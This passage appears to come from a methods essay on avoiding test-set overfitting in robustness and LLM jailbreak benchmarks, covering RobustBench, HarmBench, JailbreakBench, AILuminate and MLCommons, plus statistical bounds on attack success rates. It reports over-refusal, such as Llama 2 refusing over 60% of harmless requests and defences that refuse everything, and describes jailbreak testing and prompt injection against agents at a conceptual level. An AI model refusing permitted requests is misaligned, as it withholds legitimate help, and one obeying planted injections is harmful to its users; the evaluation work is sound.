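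Adaptation to AutoAttack is a more visible problem, because everyone knows in advance which attack will produce the score. RobustBench therefore accepts results from other attacks and lists the lowest accuracy found for each model. In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, the best CIFAR-10 model has an accuracy of 73.71%. The second-place model has 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10%.

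The drop was larger for a model whose paper had claimed 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and running one of its four attacks from 30 random starting points instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. That attack uses no gradients, so it shouldn't beat the gradient-based attacks unless something is interfering with them. Croce and colleagues added a warning that appears when it lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the other attacks reach.

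### How ImageNet's validation set became a test set

In ImageNet's yearly recognition contest, the organisers published the labels of 50,000 validation images, which entrants could use during development, and withheld the labels of a separate test set. Entrants submitted their predictions for the test images and received a score.

That arrangement didn't suit researchers who wanted to report results outside the contest, especially robustness researchers. They need the correct label to tell whether an attack has worked, and most attacks also use it to calculate their next step. The validation images had public labels, so researchers reported their results on those and kept calling them the validation set.

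Reporting final results on the validation images leaves no standard set for tuning. A careful team has to hold out part of the training images, while a less careful one may tune and report on the same 50,000 validation images. RobustBench's published image results use only 5,000 of these, so as a compromise, a team can tune on the other 45,000 and save the 5,000 for the end. If the team starts from somebody else's pretrained network, it also has to ask how that person chose it.

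### Holding out kinds of corruption and attack

New photographs don't test whether a model can handle a new kind of change. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy simulated fog, compared with between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training had made those three networks more robust to small pixel changes and, on average, to a collection of corruptions, but less robust to fog.

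The ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and bad weather, to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. It also includes four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation), so developers can leave the main 15 for the final test.

This separation is only partial, because speckle noise resembles the kinds of noise in the main set and Gaussian blur resembles some of its blurs. The similarity makes the extra corruptions useful for tuning, but it makes a good final score weaker evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar corruptions. Developers can also tune on the main 15. In 2022 RobustBench added 12 corruptions from another benchmark, ImageNet-3DCC, partly to test models that Croce and colleagues thought might have overfitted to ImageNet-C, but they continued to sort the leaderboard by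 the ImageNet-C score.

Researchers who study *unforeseen adversaries* hold out attacks in the same way. In ImageNet-UA, one such benchmark, an attacker optimises distortions such as simulated snow to cause as many errors as possible, and the developer is supposed to have trained the model without them. Once developers read about the attacks, they are no longer unforeseen. Inventing another kind of attack takes new research, which makes attacks harder to replace than photographs, since organisers can simply collect more of those.

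### A shifted test set with nothing to tune on

VQA-CP, a benchmark for models that answer questions about photographs, tests them on a kind of change absent from the training data but provides no validation data for that change. Its makers rearranged an existing collection so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. For example, "yes" may be the common answer to questions starting with "Is there a" in training but rare in the test. A model that guesses from the wording without using the picture should then do badly.

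The VQA-CP benchmark has no official validation set. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that almost all researchers using it had chosen their models on the test set. Many methods also relied on common training answers being rare in the test set. To show how much this could raise scores, the paper includes a program that ignores the picture and answers at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It got 83.25% of the yes/no questions right, compared with 72.78% for the best published method listed, but it got 55.36% on questions held out from the training data.

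Researchers can end up with a similar trick through ordinary tuning. The critique tests a method that penalizes a model for giving the expected answer when the question is paired with a random picture. The table shows percent accuracy at different strengths of this penalty. "Harder questions" are those with answers other than yes, no or a number.

| Penalty strength | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, harder questions | Held-out training questions |
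|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.82 | 42.98 | 43.95 | 64.73 |
| 5 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 45.99 | 59.28 |
| 12 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 44.20 | 54.24 |

A researcher who tunes for the best overall test score will choose a strength of 12 and report 55.37%, ahead of the best published result in the comparison, 52.01%. At that strength, though, the method gains only a quarter of a point on the harder questions and loses more than 10 points on questions like those in training. A strength of 5 is better on the harder questions.

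A larger test set would not have solved this problem, because luck explains little of the 55.37% score. The model does perform that well when the answers shift in this way. But the researcher used the test set to find out how they shift, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would perform under an unseen shift.

The critique recommends testing the same model on 8,000 held-out training questions, which would have exposed the loss in the last column. Some researchers had already used held-out training questions to choose settings or decide when to stop training, and reported that this worked well enough. For new benchmarks, the critique recommends including several kinds and degrees of shift, so that developers can tune on one kind and report results on another. ImageNet-C's extra corruptions allow this.

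### Limiting what a leaderboard reveals

Organisers who keep their labels secret still reveal some information about them with every score they report. They can limit this by restricting the number of submissions, as Brendel and colleagues planned, or by revealing less about each submission.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a method for running leaderboards, displays a new score only if it beats the record by a set step. If the organisers set the step to one percentage point and round displayed scores to whole percentages, the record can rise at most 100 times, however many submissions arrive. Later submissions can therefore depend on the secret data in far fewer ways than if every score were shown.

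The table shows how much this helps, using the earlier method of counting every possible series of results. It gives the error that the method allows, with 95% confidence, for 1,000 submissions on 10,000 images.

| What submitters learn | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the end (a fixed list) | 2.3 points |
| The Ladder's record, in steps of 5 points | 7.2 points |
| The Ladder's record, in steps of 1 point | 13 points |
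| The exact score of every submission | 68 points |

(These are worst cases, before rounding the displayed score. Real errors are usually much smaller.)

Larger steps give better protection but hide more real progress. With a step of 5 points, the Ladder would not show any of the gaps between neighbouring models at the top of RobustBench. A team whose submission fails to set a record doesn't learn whether it came close. Even with the best step size, the error bound in Blum and Hardt's analysis shrinks only with the cube root of the number of images, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many images.

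In the *reusable holdout*, which Dwork and several colleagues proposed in 2015, the developer has one set of data to use freely, and the organisers keep a secret set from the same source. The organisers score each submission on both sets. If the two scores are close, they return the score on the developer's own data, which reveals almost nothing about the secret set. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, they return the secret score with random noise added. After returning a fixed number of these noisy scores, they stop returning scores altogether. They also add noise to the threshold, so that no single secret item has much influence on the results.

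The secret set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but with roughly the square root of the budget, so the method works best when developers rarely overfit. It suits adversarial training poorly, because a network is usually much more robust on its training images than on new ones. If the developer's data were the training images, nearly every submission would use up part of the budget. A separate public development set would work better for the comparison.

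Both methods assume that the secret items are a random sample of the cases that matter and that people can access them only through the organisers. Neither could protect RobustBench in its present form, because its images are public and anyone can score a model on them as often as they like.

### Secrecy and reproducibility

To keep the data secret, the organisers have to run every program themselves. The 2017 final used 100 cloud machines, and each program had 500 seconds to process 100 images. This limit excluded slower attacks, even those a real attacker would have had time to run.

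Outsiders also can't inspect secret images, which may differ from the ones they replace. The DEV images were public, so Sharma and colleagues could test the standard network Inception-V3 on the unaltered images. It misclassified only 3.1% of them. Another standard network, ResNet-50, misclassifies 23.5% of ImageNet's validation images, according to Croce and colleagues. The networks are different, but the DEV images were probably much easier. The organisers had used a classifier to propose the labels, which may have favoured images that classifiers get right.

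Publishing everything makes mistakes easier to find and correct. In 2022 Croce and colleagues removed an unnecessary resizing step from RobustBench's evaluation of corrupted ImageNet images, and the top two models swapped places. Outsiders can also try stronger attacks on the same images, and such attacks have lowered some of the listed accuracies.

Brendel and colleagues planned to keep the test images secret until the competition ended and then release them. Teams had to publish their code to take part in the final ranking. Others could then check the results, but the next competition would need new images. A test set that stays secret can be reused, and the organisers of AILuminate, a safety benchmark for language models, keep their official prompts confidential.

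A leaderboard with public images could occasionally test models on secret ones. RobustBench already requires submitters to share their checkpoints, so its organisers could run the same attacks on the same frozen models using newly collected images. Scores could change because of overfitting, because the new images differ in difficulty, or both, but models whose scores fell much further than those of comparable models would be worth investigating.

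## How LLM security benchmarks divide their data

Designers of image benchmarks mainly have to decide who may see the test images and when. Designers of jailbreak benchmarks have to decide the same for their harmful requests, as well as who may use the judge and which language models attackers may practice on, because an attacker can tune to the judge or to those models.

Four LLM security benchmarks differ in how they divide their data. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) published 510 harmful behaviours and set 100 of them aside for development. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) published 100 behaviours with a leaderboard built on RobustBench's code. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a general safety test for chatbots with both practice and hidden prompts. The test comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks.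 *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the first full run of a jailbreak test that MLCommons built from the practice prompts.

| Benchmark | Open for tuning | Reserved | Judge | Target models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 100 behaviours | 410 behaviours, public but off limits for tuning | One for development, another for final scores | Some attacks use models that also count in the results |
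| JailbreakBench | 100 public behaviours | No reserved set described | Public, but submissions may not use it | Attackers may tune on the target |
| AILuminate | About 12,000 practice prompts | About 12,000 hidden prompts | Several models combined, with people checking a sample | It uses no jailbreaks, so there are none to tune |
| MLCommons Jailbreak v1.0 | About 15 prompts, for choosing attack settings | The finished attack prompts stay secret | The models inside it stay secret | Models that helped build attacks are excluded, with one exception |

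### HarmBench's behaviours

HarmBench's validation set has 40 ordinary requests and 20 each of requests that come with a passage of text, requests for copyrighted material and requests that come with an image. The test set has 160 ordinary requests, 80 with a passage of text, 80 for copyrighted material and 90 with an image. Mazeika and colleagues forbid anyone to tune an attack or defence on the test behaviours, or on behaviours that mean the same thing.

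The split is meant to help measure how well automated attacks work without a person adjusting them to each request. An attack may still search separately for each test behaviour, but researchers may not change its settings after seeing which test behaviours it failed to elicit.

The validation set is only large enough for coarse choices. With 40 ordinary requests, an ASR near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the 160 in the test set. A researcher can use these 40 requests to reject a setting that hardly works, but not to rank two settings that differ by a few points.

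All 510 behaviours are public, so the rule against tuning on the test set depends on researchers following it. Readers can quickly check a later paper by looking at how many behaviours it used. Results on 320 text behaviours, or on 160 ordinary ones, match the test set. Results on 400 or 200 include the validation behaviours, which is a reason to ask what the researchers used for tuning. Even when the number matches, they may have tuned on the test set.

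Researchers can also tune an attack on test data by accident. JailbreakBench took 27 of its 100 behaviours from HarmBench or from the 2023 competition that preceded it, and it records their source but not whether they belong to HarmBench's validation set or its test set. If they were split in the same proportion as HarmBench's ordinary requests, about 22 of them would be test behaviours. A team that tuned its attack on JailbreakBench and then reported a HarmBench test score would have tuned on those 22, even if it never used HarmBench itself for tuning.

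The division doesn't extend to the target models. HarmBench compares 18 attack methods on 33 models. One method builds its prompts on four of them, two Llama 2 models and two Vicuna models, and then tries the prompts on all 33. Its success on those four shows what an attacker can do with access to the target, while its success on the other 29 shows whether the prompts transfer to new models. An average over all 33 mixes the two, so a measure of transfer should exclude the four.

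### HarmBench's two judges

According to Mazeika and colleagues, the developers of PAIR and a related attack used the same classifier to guide the search and to compute their reported attack success rate. HarmBench uses two judges to keep attacks from overfitting to the one that scores them. The test judge is a Llama 2 model trained to recognise successful attacks, and the validation judge is a Mistral model trained on half of the same examples. Attacks may use the validation judge or a judge supplied by their developers, but they may not use the test judge.

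On about 600 responses that people had labelled, the validation judge agreed with the human labels 88.6% of the time and the test judge 93.2%. Mazeika and colleagues count 51 errors for the validation judge and 41 for the test judge, with 26 in common, and conclude that the judges are distinct enough. (An agreement of 88.6% would mean about 68 errors, so one of the figures for the validation judge is probably wrong.)

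The overlap is larger than that conclusion suggests. If the two judges erred independently, they would have shared only three or four errors. The test judge instead repeats about half of the validation judge's errors, or 38% if the validation judge made 68. These counts include missed successes as well as false ones, so they only roughly indicate how many false successes both judges would accept.

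The 93.2% is also a development score. To build the test judge, Mazeika and colleagues first adjusted the instructions for GPT-4 until its verdicts agreed well with the labelled responses. They then trained the Llama 2 model to imitate GPT-4 in 15 rounds, and its accuracy on the same labelled responses rose steadily.

Chao and colleagues later tested this judge on 300 other responses. They also tested GPT-4, with instructions from the same earlier paper as in HarmBench's comparison.

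| Judge | Agreement with people on HarmBench's responses | Agreement with people on JailbreakBench's responses |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's test judge | 93.2% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 90.3% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 66.9% | 72.0% |

HarmBench's judge lost 15 points while the other two gained a little, so harder responses alone don't explain the drop. Overfitting is only one possible reason for it. Of the 300 examples, 100 were harmless questions that look harmful, and the judge wrongly flagged many of them. It was built to score responses to harmful requests, so it may never have learned to handle such questions. The two benchmarks also define success differently. HarmBench counts a clear attempt to comply, even if the result doesn't work, while JailbreakBench requires specific harmful content.

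### JailbreakBench and AdvBench

Chao and colleagues present their 100 harmful behaviours as a single public set. They place no limits on an attack's settings because they wanted a benchmark for adaptive attacks. As with images, the successes of an attack tuned on this set still show where the model is vulnerable (if the judge is right), but the attack could succeed less often on other requests.

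A developer who tries 20 filter settings on these 100 behaviours and submits the best one is in the same position as the team in the running example. To avoid this, the developer would have to tune on other requests and use these 100 only for the final test.

The leaderboard shows little about how much tuning an attack needed. It lists the average number of queries per behaviour, which was only two for one attack on Vicuna. That average excludes the queries used beforehand to improve the attack's template and find a good starting point.

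JailbreakBench also archives successful attack prompts, partly so that developers can train defences on them. Prompts used this way are development data for those defences. Chao and colleagues tested several existing defences with prompts that attackers had built against the undefended models, and they note that the resulting attack success rate is only a lower bound on the rate for an attacker who adapts to the defence.

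A defence that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero. To detect such defences, the benchmark pairs each harmful behaviour with a harmless request on the same topic, and the organisers flag any defence that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. This threshold catches only extreme cases, since Llama 2 refused over 60% of the harmless requests with no added defence. Both the harmful behaviours and the harmless requests are public, so a developer can tune a defence to both.

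The rules are stricter for the judge, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Anyone can download it, but submitted attacks and defences may not use it. The organisers also reserve the right to read the submitted prompts and flag entries with many false successes. (All six people who developed PAIR took part in building JailbreakBench.)

Chao and colleagues picked this judge, a Llama model, from six candidates by comparing their verdicts with human labels on the 300 examples. It agreed with the labels on 90.7% and GPT-4 on 90.3%, a difference of one example. They preferred the Llama model mainly because its weights are public and can't change without warning. The 90.7% is a development score, but because the top two candidates were so close, selection probably inflated it by a percentage point at most. It matters more whether the labelled responses represent the ones the judge will score.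 The 200 jailbreak responses in the set all responded to requests from AdvBench, an older collection that supplied only 18 of the benchmark's own 100 behaviours, and most of these responses came from attacks on one model, Vicuna.

AdvBench was released in 2023 with the paper that introduced GCG, and many later studies of attacks used all or part of it. Mazeika and colleagues state that before HarmBench, only their own 2023 competition had an official set of held-out behaviours for automated attacks. By their account, AdvBench had no official split, though researchers could still make their own.

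Many requests in AdvBench repeat others in different words, so dividing it takes some care. Mazeika and colleagues removed requests with the same meaning, which left 58 distinct behaviours. If each behaviour in a collection appears in five wordings and a researcher randomly picks 20% of the entries for development, a test entry has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of having at least one of its four rewordings in the development set. The researcher should therefore group the rewordings first, then assign each whole group to development or testing.

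### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language, covering 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. About 12,000 of the prompts form a public practice set, which developers can run as often as they like. MLCommons keeps the rest hidden and uses them to give systems their official grades, so people outside MLCommons can't tune on them.

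Having two large sets also makes overfitting measurable. A system trained on the practice prompts should do better on those than on the official ones. Suppose a system responds unsafely to 5% of prompts. With 12,000 independent prompts in each set, the difference between its two rates has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a gap of one point is very unlikely to be chance. In a single hazard category with 1,000 prompts in each set, the standard error is about one point, so the same gap could be chance. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult.

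Each result MLCommons reports still reveals some information about the hidden set. AILuminate's grades have only five levels, from Poor to Excellent, so a small improvement will usually leave a grade unchanged, much as the Ladder ignores small gains. But a report contains 13 grades, one overall and one for each hazard, which allows 5¹³ possible reports, or more than a billion. An exact overall score on 12,000 prompts has only 12,001 possible values. A developer who could order many reports might therefore learn more from the grades than from a single percentage.

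Keeping test data secret also restricts which systems the organisers can test. Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models for the jailbreak benchmark, partly because this let them control who stored the prompts. A company that hosts a closed model could keep a copy of every prompt it receives.

Organisers can also restrict access to their prompts or replace them, rather than hide them permanently. Maple and colleagues mention SORRY-Bench, whose makers control access to the data and release it in numbered versions, and JBDistill, which generates new prompts to replace old ones.

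### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark as a worked case

Maple and colleagues tested eight models on 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They submitted each request unchanged, then in versions altered by jailbreak attacks. The results cover eleven attacks, after the team excluded a twelfth that its judge couldn't handle. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the attacks. They call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the *Resilience Gap*.

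The team chose the attack settings, the requests, the judge and the models before computing these figures, and it used different data for each choice.

| Choice | Data that influenced it | Overlap with the final results |
|---|---|---|
| Attack settings | About 15 prompts on three models | No prompts, but one of the three models |
| The 264 requests | About 12,000 practice prompts on 12 systems | The chosen requests are the final ones; the paper doesn't say whether any of the 12 systems are among the eight |
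| Judge | 859 labelled responses | The judge's published error rates come from the comparison that selected it |
| Models to test | Download counts | None, since the choice didn't depend on safety scores |

The team chose the most downloaded models in a hosting company's catalogue, with at most one per developer in each of two size classes. This rule prevented the team from picking models that would make the attacks look strong or weak.

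#### Attack settings chosen on 15 prompts

Most of the attacks have several settings. The team tried a range of them on about 15 development prompts, generally one per hazard, against Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 7B. It kept the settings with the highest attack success rates and left the development prompts out of the final results.

Luck on those 15 prompts therefore can't inflate the final scores, but it can lead the team to choose a weaker attack setting. Suppose one setting has a true ASR of 40% and another 30%, and the team gets one response per prompt from each of the three models. If all 45 responses are independent, the weaker setting has about a 16% chance of looking better. If each attack always succeeds or fails on all three models together, there are only 15 independent cases and the chance is about 28%. Choosing the weaker setting makes the final attacks less effective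 than they could have been, so the models may look somewhat safer than they are.

#### A model on both sides

Maple and colleagues had a rule against testing any model used to create or tune an attack. After running the tests, they found that they had broken it with Qwen2.5 7B, which was one of the three models used to choose settings and had also written the prompts for one attack. They kept both the model and the attack in the results, disclosed the overlap, and warned that the model's Resilience Gap may be too high.

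They also calculated how much the affected attack could matter. Let R be Qwen's rate of unsafe responses over all eleven attacks, and a its rate under the affected one. If the attacks carry equal weight, removing that attack lowers the average by

(a − R) / 10

Since a can't exceed 100%, the reduction is at most (1 − R)/10, which is 7 points when R is 30% and 5 points when R is 50%. Maple and colleagues report that a change this size would not alter the model's grade.

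The bound covers only the attack that used Qwen to write prompts. The team also used Qwen when choosing settings for the other attacks, so those settings may suit Qwen better than they suit a model the team hadn't used. The bound doesn't account for this advantage, and new prompts don't remove it, because the settings were still chosen with Qwen. To measure it, the team would have to choose the settings again without Qwen and repeat the test.

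The overlap may also have affected the comparison between small and large models. The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five large ones averaged roughly zero. Two of the three models used to choose the settings were small, so the settings may have favoured attacks that work on small models. The comparison also covers few systems, so Maple and colleagues call the size difference preliminary. However, practising on older Gemma and DeepSeek models gave the attacks no obvious advantage against the newer large models from both families, which gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

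Before testing begins for the next version, the team plans to check the candidate models against a record of every model used to build attacks or judges. It will compare underlying checkpoints instead of product names, because a hosting company may offer the same model under a different name, as happened with Qwen.

#### Requests chosen by how systems respond

The team selected the 264 requests from the practice prompts by several criteria, not at random. It ran the practice set on 12 systems and kept the prompts for which the judge found at least two responses unsafe. From these, it took the 75 prompts for each hazard that had the most safe responses. Two reviewers then picked 24 from each 75, preferring short and direct requests that would be easy to transform.

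Every chosen request had therefore drawn unsafe responses from at least 2 of the 12 systems (16.7%). In the final test, 11.08% of responses were unsafe without attacks. The drop was much larger for violent crime, where the judge found 3 of the eight models' 192 responses unsafe (1.56%).

Maple and colleagues don't explain this drop, but choosing prompts that got unsafe verdicts by chance could produce one. Suppose a category has 1,000 practice prompts, and each has a 5% chance of an unsafe verdict from any system, independently. About 118 of them would get two or more unsafe verdicts from the 12 systems by chance, and about 99 of those would get exactly two. Of those 118, the 75 with the most safe responses would all have a measured rate of 16.7%, although their true rate is 5%. Eight new systems would give unsafe responses to these prompts about 5% of the time.

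If the tested systems were among the original 12 and repeated their earlier responses, their average rate on the chosen requests would stay at 16.7%, because the team had picked requests on which those systems had failed. If attacks then raised the rate to 20% for both new and original systems, the Resilience Gap would be 15 points for the new systems and about 3 points for the original ones, even though both groups resisted attacks equally well.

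The drop may have causes other than luck. The eight models may be more cautious than the 12, and the reviewers' preference for direct requests may have favoured ones that are easy to refuse. The judge, however, could have raised the rate. The team used its own judge for the screening, so a prompt was more likely to be chosen if that judge tended to mark harmless answers to it as unsafe, and the judge would probably do the same in the final test.

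Screening also removed every request that all 12 systems handled safely. The benchmark therefore can't measure how well jailbreaks work on those requests, which models seem to refuse most reliably.

The requests come from the public practice set, so developers could have trained their models on them. Such training would lower the rate without attacks, perhaps by more than the rate under attack, which would widen the gap between the two. Maple and colleagues keep the altered prompts and the choice of attacks secret, and they plan to draw future requests from the hidden official set.

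#### Error rates that don't fit the results

The team chose a judge by comparing several combinations of models on 859 human-labelled responses, which came from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 systems. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, and a single reviewer labelled the rest. The team picked the combination with the best balance of errors, which missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

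These rates can't apply to the responses in the final test. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, even for a model that never gave an unsafe response. The benchmark reported 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them. The judge must have made far fewer false alarms in the final test than on the labelled set, perhaps because the labelled set contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

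Selecting the best of several judges would normally make that judge's error rates look too low. Here the difference between the two sets of responses was much larger and in the opposite direction, so readers can't use the published error rates to correct the unsafe rates. To get usable error rates, the team would need people to label a random sample of the final responses, ideally for each model and attack. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise, and they withhold each model's results for individual hazards until they can attach margins of error.

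### Dividing tests for agents

An AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, to make it work for the attacker instead of the user. Maple and colleagues leave agents out of their benchmark but describe two others that include agents. AgentDojo tests injection attacks and defences in environments that change as the agent acts, and WASP does so for agents that browse the web.

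A test case for prompt injection combines at least a user's task and an attacker's goal, so 10 tasks and 5 goals make 50 combinations. If a developer sets aside 10 of these at random, the other 40 will almost certainly still include every task and every goal. The score on the 10 therefore measures how the defence handles familiar goals in new combinations. To support a claim about new goals, the developer has to set aside every combination that uses certain goals.

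The definition of success needs the same care. WASP distinguishes between diverting an agent from the user's task and getting it to complete the attacker's. If a developer tunes a defence to prevent completion, the agent may still be easily diverted but fail at the attacker's task for other reasons, such as a lack of skill. A more capable agent with the same defence might then complete that task, and testing the old agent on new cases wouldn't reveal this.

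## Reporting a result that was picked from many

In the running example, the best of the team's 20 filter settings let through 12 of the 100 attacks. All 20 settings have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, but the team doesn't know that. It can report its result in four ways, listed here in order of preference.

| What the team does | What the number estimates | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
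| Freezes the chosen setting and scores it once on unused prompts | The true ASR of that setting | New prompts |
| Splits the 100 prompts, or repeats the choice inside several splits | The true ASR of a setting chosen on fewer prompts, or the average result of the choosing procedure | A less precise score and, with a single split, a worse choice |
| Corrects the 12% or widens its bound | The true ASR of the chosen setting, if the method's assumptions hold | A complete record of the candidates |
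| Calls the 12% a validation result and publishes the results of all 20 settings | Nothing about new prompts by itself | The work of releasing the records |

The order reflects how much can go wrong with each method. A score on unused prompts is valid even if the team has forgotten how many settings it tried, whereas a correction needs that number. With only 100 prompts, though, a corrected bound that uses all of them may be tighter than one from a split.

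### One score on unused prompts

The team has used all its prompts, so it has to collect more, ideally from the same source. Suppose it collects 400, keeps the attack, target model and judge the same, and runs the attack once against the frozen setting. The attack succeeds on 80 prompts, so the score is 20%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

The 95% upper bound is the true ASR at which a count this low or lower would occur only 5% of the time. For 80 successes in 400, the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact binomial calculation, gives a bound of 23.6%. The calculation is valid because the setting was fixed before anyone attacked it with these prompts. It would still be valid if the team had first tried thousands of settings, designing each one after seeing the score of the last.

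The final test takes only 400 attack runs, compared with the 2,000 used to compare 20 settings on 100 prompts. Finding and checking new prompts is usually harder than running the attack on them.

If the team goes back to tuning because the score is disappointing, the 400 prompts become development data. The team should then report the 20% alongside any later results, and collect a new set of prompts to test the next winner.

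### Splitting the 100 prompts

If the team can't get new prompts, it can use 50 of the old ones to choose a setting and the other 50 to score it. The score will average 20%, the true rate, but its standard error is 5.7 points. If the attack succeeds on 10 of the 50, the 95% upper bound is 31.6%.

Choosing on fewer prompts also makes it harder to pick the best setting. This makes no difference here, because all the settings are equally good. But if their true ASRs were spread around 20% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the setting chosen on 50 prompts would have an average true ASR of 17.4%, compared with 16.6% for one chosen on 100 (assuming independent errors, as before).

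The team can still choose a setting on half the prompts and score it on the other half after seeing all 100 results for every setting, provided it wrote the list of 20 settings before it saw any results. It divides the prompts at random, chooses a setting from the first half's results by a fixed rule, and ships that setting. It can't keep the setting that won on all 100 prompts and score it on 50 of them, because it used those 50 to choose the setting. It also can't try several random divisions and report the one with the best score.

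Nested cross-validation lets the team use all 100 prompts in the score instead of half. The team divides the prompts into five portions of 20. For each portion, it picks a setting using the other 80 prompts and scores that setting on the 20. It then averages the five scores. A filter setting needs no training, so the team can calculate all of this from the 2,000 results in its logs.

In the running example this average would again centre on 20%. It estimates how well the team does on average when it tries these 20 settings on 80 prompts and keeps the best. It isn't the ASR of any one setting, because the five rounds may pick different ones.

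That average is less useful to a customer who installs only one filter. Rink and Brannath (2023), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, therefore use cross-validation only to shortlist models, and estimate the chosen model's performance on separate data. The precision of nested cross-validation is also hard to estimate. Each prompt contributes one result, which suggests a standard error of about 4 points, but the five choices were made using overlapping sets of prompts, so the five scores are not independent.

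### SIREN: scoring the tuning procedure

Many teams now leave the tuning to a program that writes prompts, tests them and revises them until it has used up a budget. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes a way of reporting the results, called SIREN. Its target is the quality of the tuning procedure, measured by the average score on new items of whatever the tuner returns for a given budget. In symbols,

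θ(B) = E[ μ(W_new, â(B; D)) ]

Here D is the development sample, B is the budget, â(B; D) is the configuration the tuner returns, and μ is that configuration's average score on a new item W_new.

SIREN works in four steps.

1. The tuner finishes its search, and the team freezes a shortlist of candidates.
2. The team takes a separate pool of items that the tuner never used, and divides it at random into two halves. It does this ten times.
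3. In each division, the first half gives every candidate a weight according to its score, and the second half measures the candidates. SIREN takes the weighted average of the second-half scores, then averages over the ten divisions.
4. To get an interval, SIREN randomly reweights the items 2,000 times. The calculation allows for luck in the half that measures and also for luck in the half that sets the weights.

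The guarantee is narrower than this target because it treats the completed search and the shortlist as fixed. The interval doesn't account for the chance that a second search would have found a different shortlist.

SIREN gives a candidate with score s a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), and its main experiments use τ = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so these weights hardly differ. In the running example, a setting that blocks 88% of attacks would get 5.4% of the weight, and 19 others that block 80% would get 5.0% each. The result would be close to the plain average of the shortlist, which is of little use to a team that ships only its top setting. With τ = 0.01, the top setting would get 99% of the weight. But SIREN's theory requires a smooth rule, and in a simulation with near-ties, intervals based on taking the best candidate contained the right value only 89.8% of the time, compared with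 93.7% to 96.0% for the smooth weights.

On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, across 11 models and four budgets with a random-search tuner, the best score in the shortlist was on average 3.06 points above the reference value, while SIREN's was within 0.01 points of it. But the reference value uses the same smooth weights as SIREN, so some of the 3.06 points may be a real advantage of the winner over the rest of the shortlist. The paper warns that such differences can mix estimation error with a difference between reporting rules.

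### Bonferroni bounds

Suppose the team has no new prompts and wants to keep the setting that did best across all 100. The ordinary 95% upper bound for 12 successes in 100 is 18.7%, which is below the true rate of 20%.

With 20 equally good settings and independent errors, the ordinary bound is too low whenever the winning count is 13 or less. This happens about 62% of the time, although the bound should fail only 5% of the time.

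The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% failure rate among the 20 settings, so that each bound may fail only 0.25% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 20 fails is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%. If none fails, the winner's doesn't either, whichever setting that is. For 12 successes in 100, the team looks for the true ASR p at which

P(12 or fewer successes in 100) = 0.05 / 20

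and finds p = 23.7%. In the running example with independent errors, a bound calculated this way fails 4.6% of the time.

| What the team reports | Score | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 100, ignoring the selection | 12% | 18.7% (not valid) |
| 12 of 100, Bonferroni for 20 settings | 12% | 23.7% |
| 10 of 50, after choosing on the other 50 | 20% | 31.6% |
| 80 of 400 fresh prompts | 20% | 23.6% |

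(The last two rows use the average result for a setting with a true ASR of 20%.)

The Bonferroni bound is far tighter than the bound from splitting and about equal to the bound from 400 fresh prompts. This is partly because it starts from an observed ASR of 12%, which chance made low enough to offset the widening from the correction. If one setting were clearly better than the rest, with a true ASR of 10%, chance would offset less of the widening. Typical counts would then give bounds of 21.2% by Bonferroni and 19.9% by splitting.

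The bound puts the true ASR at no more than 23.7% but doesn't show where in that range it lies. Readers who see "12%, at most 23.7%" will probably remember the 12%, which is about 8 points too low.

The Bonferroni correction works for any correlation between the settings, so its interval is wider than necessary when the settings tend to fail on the same prompts. Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, give the version for normally distributed scores. The two-sided interval for the best of n candidates is its score plus or minus z standard errors, where z is the 1 − α/(2n) quantile of the standard normal distribution. For 20 candidates and α = 5%, z is 3.02 instead of the usual 1.96. They also cite a proof that the 1 − α/(n + 1) quantile is enough when the errors are independent and have equal variance, which lowers z to 2.82.

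### The zoom correction

A pool may include settings that had no chance of winning, such as one misconfigured so that it blocked nothing. The Bonferroni correction widens the winner's confidence interval to account for every setting in the pool, including these. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduces the *zoom correction*, which accounts mainly for settings that could plausibly have won.

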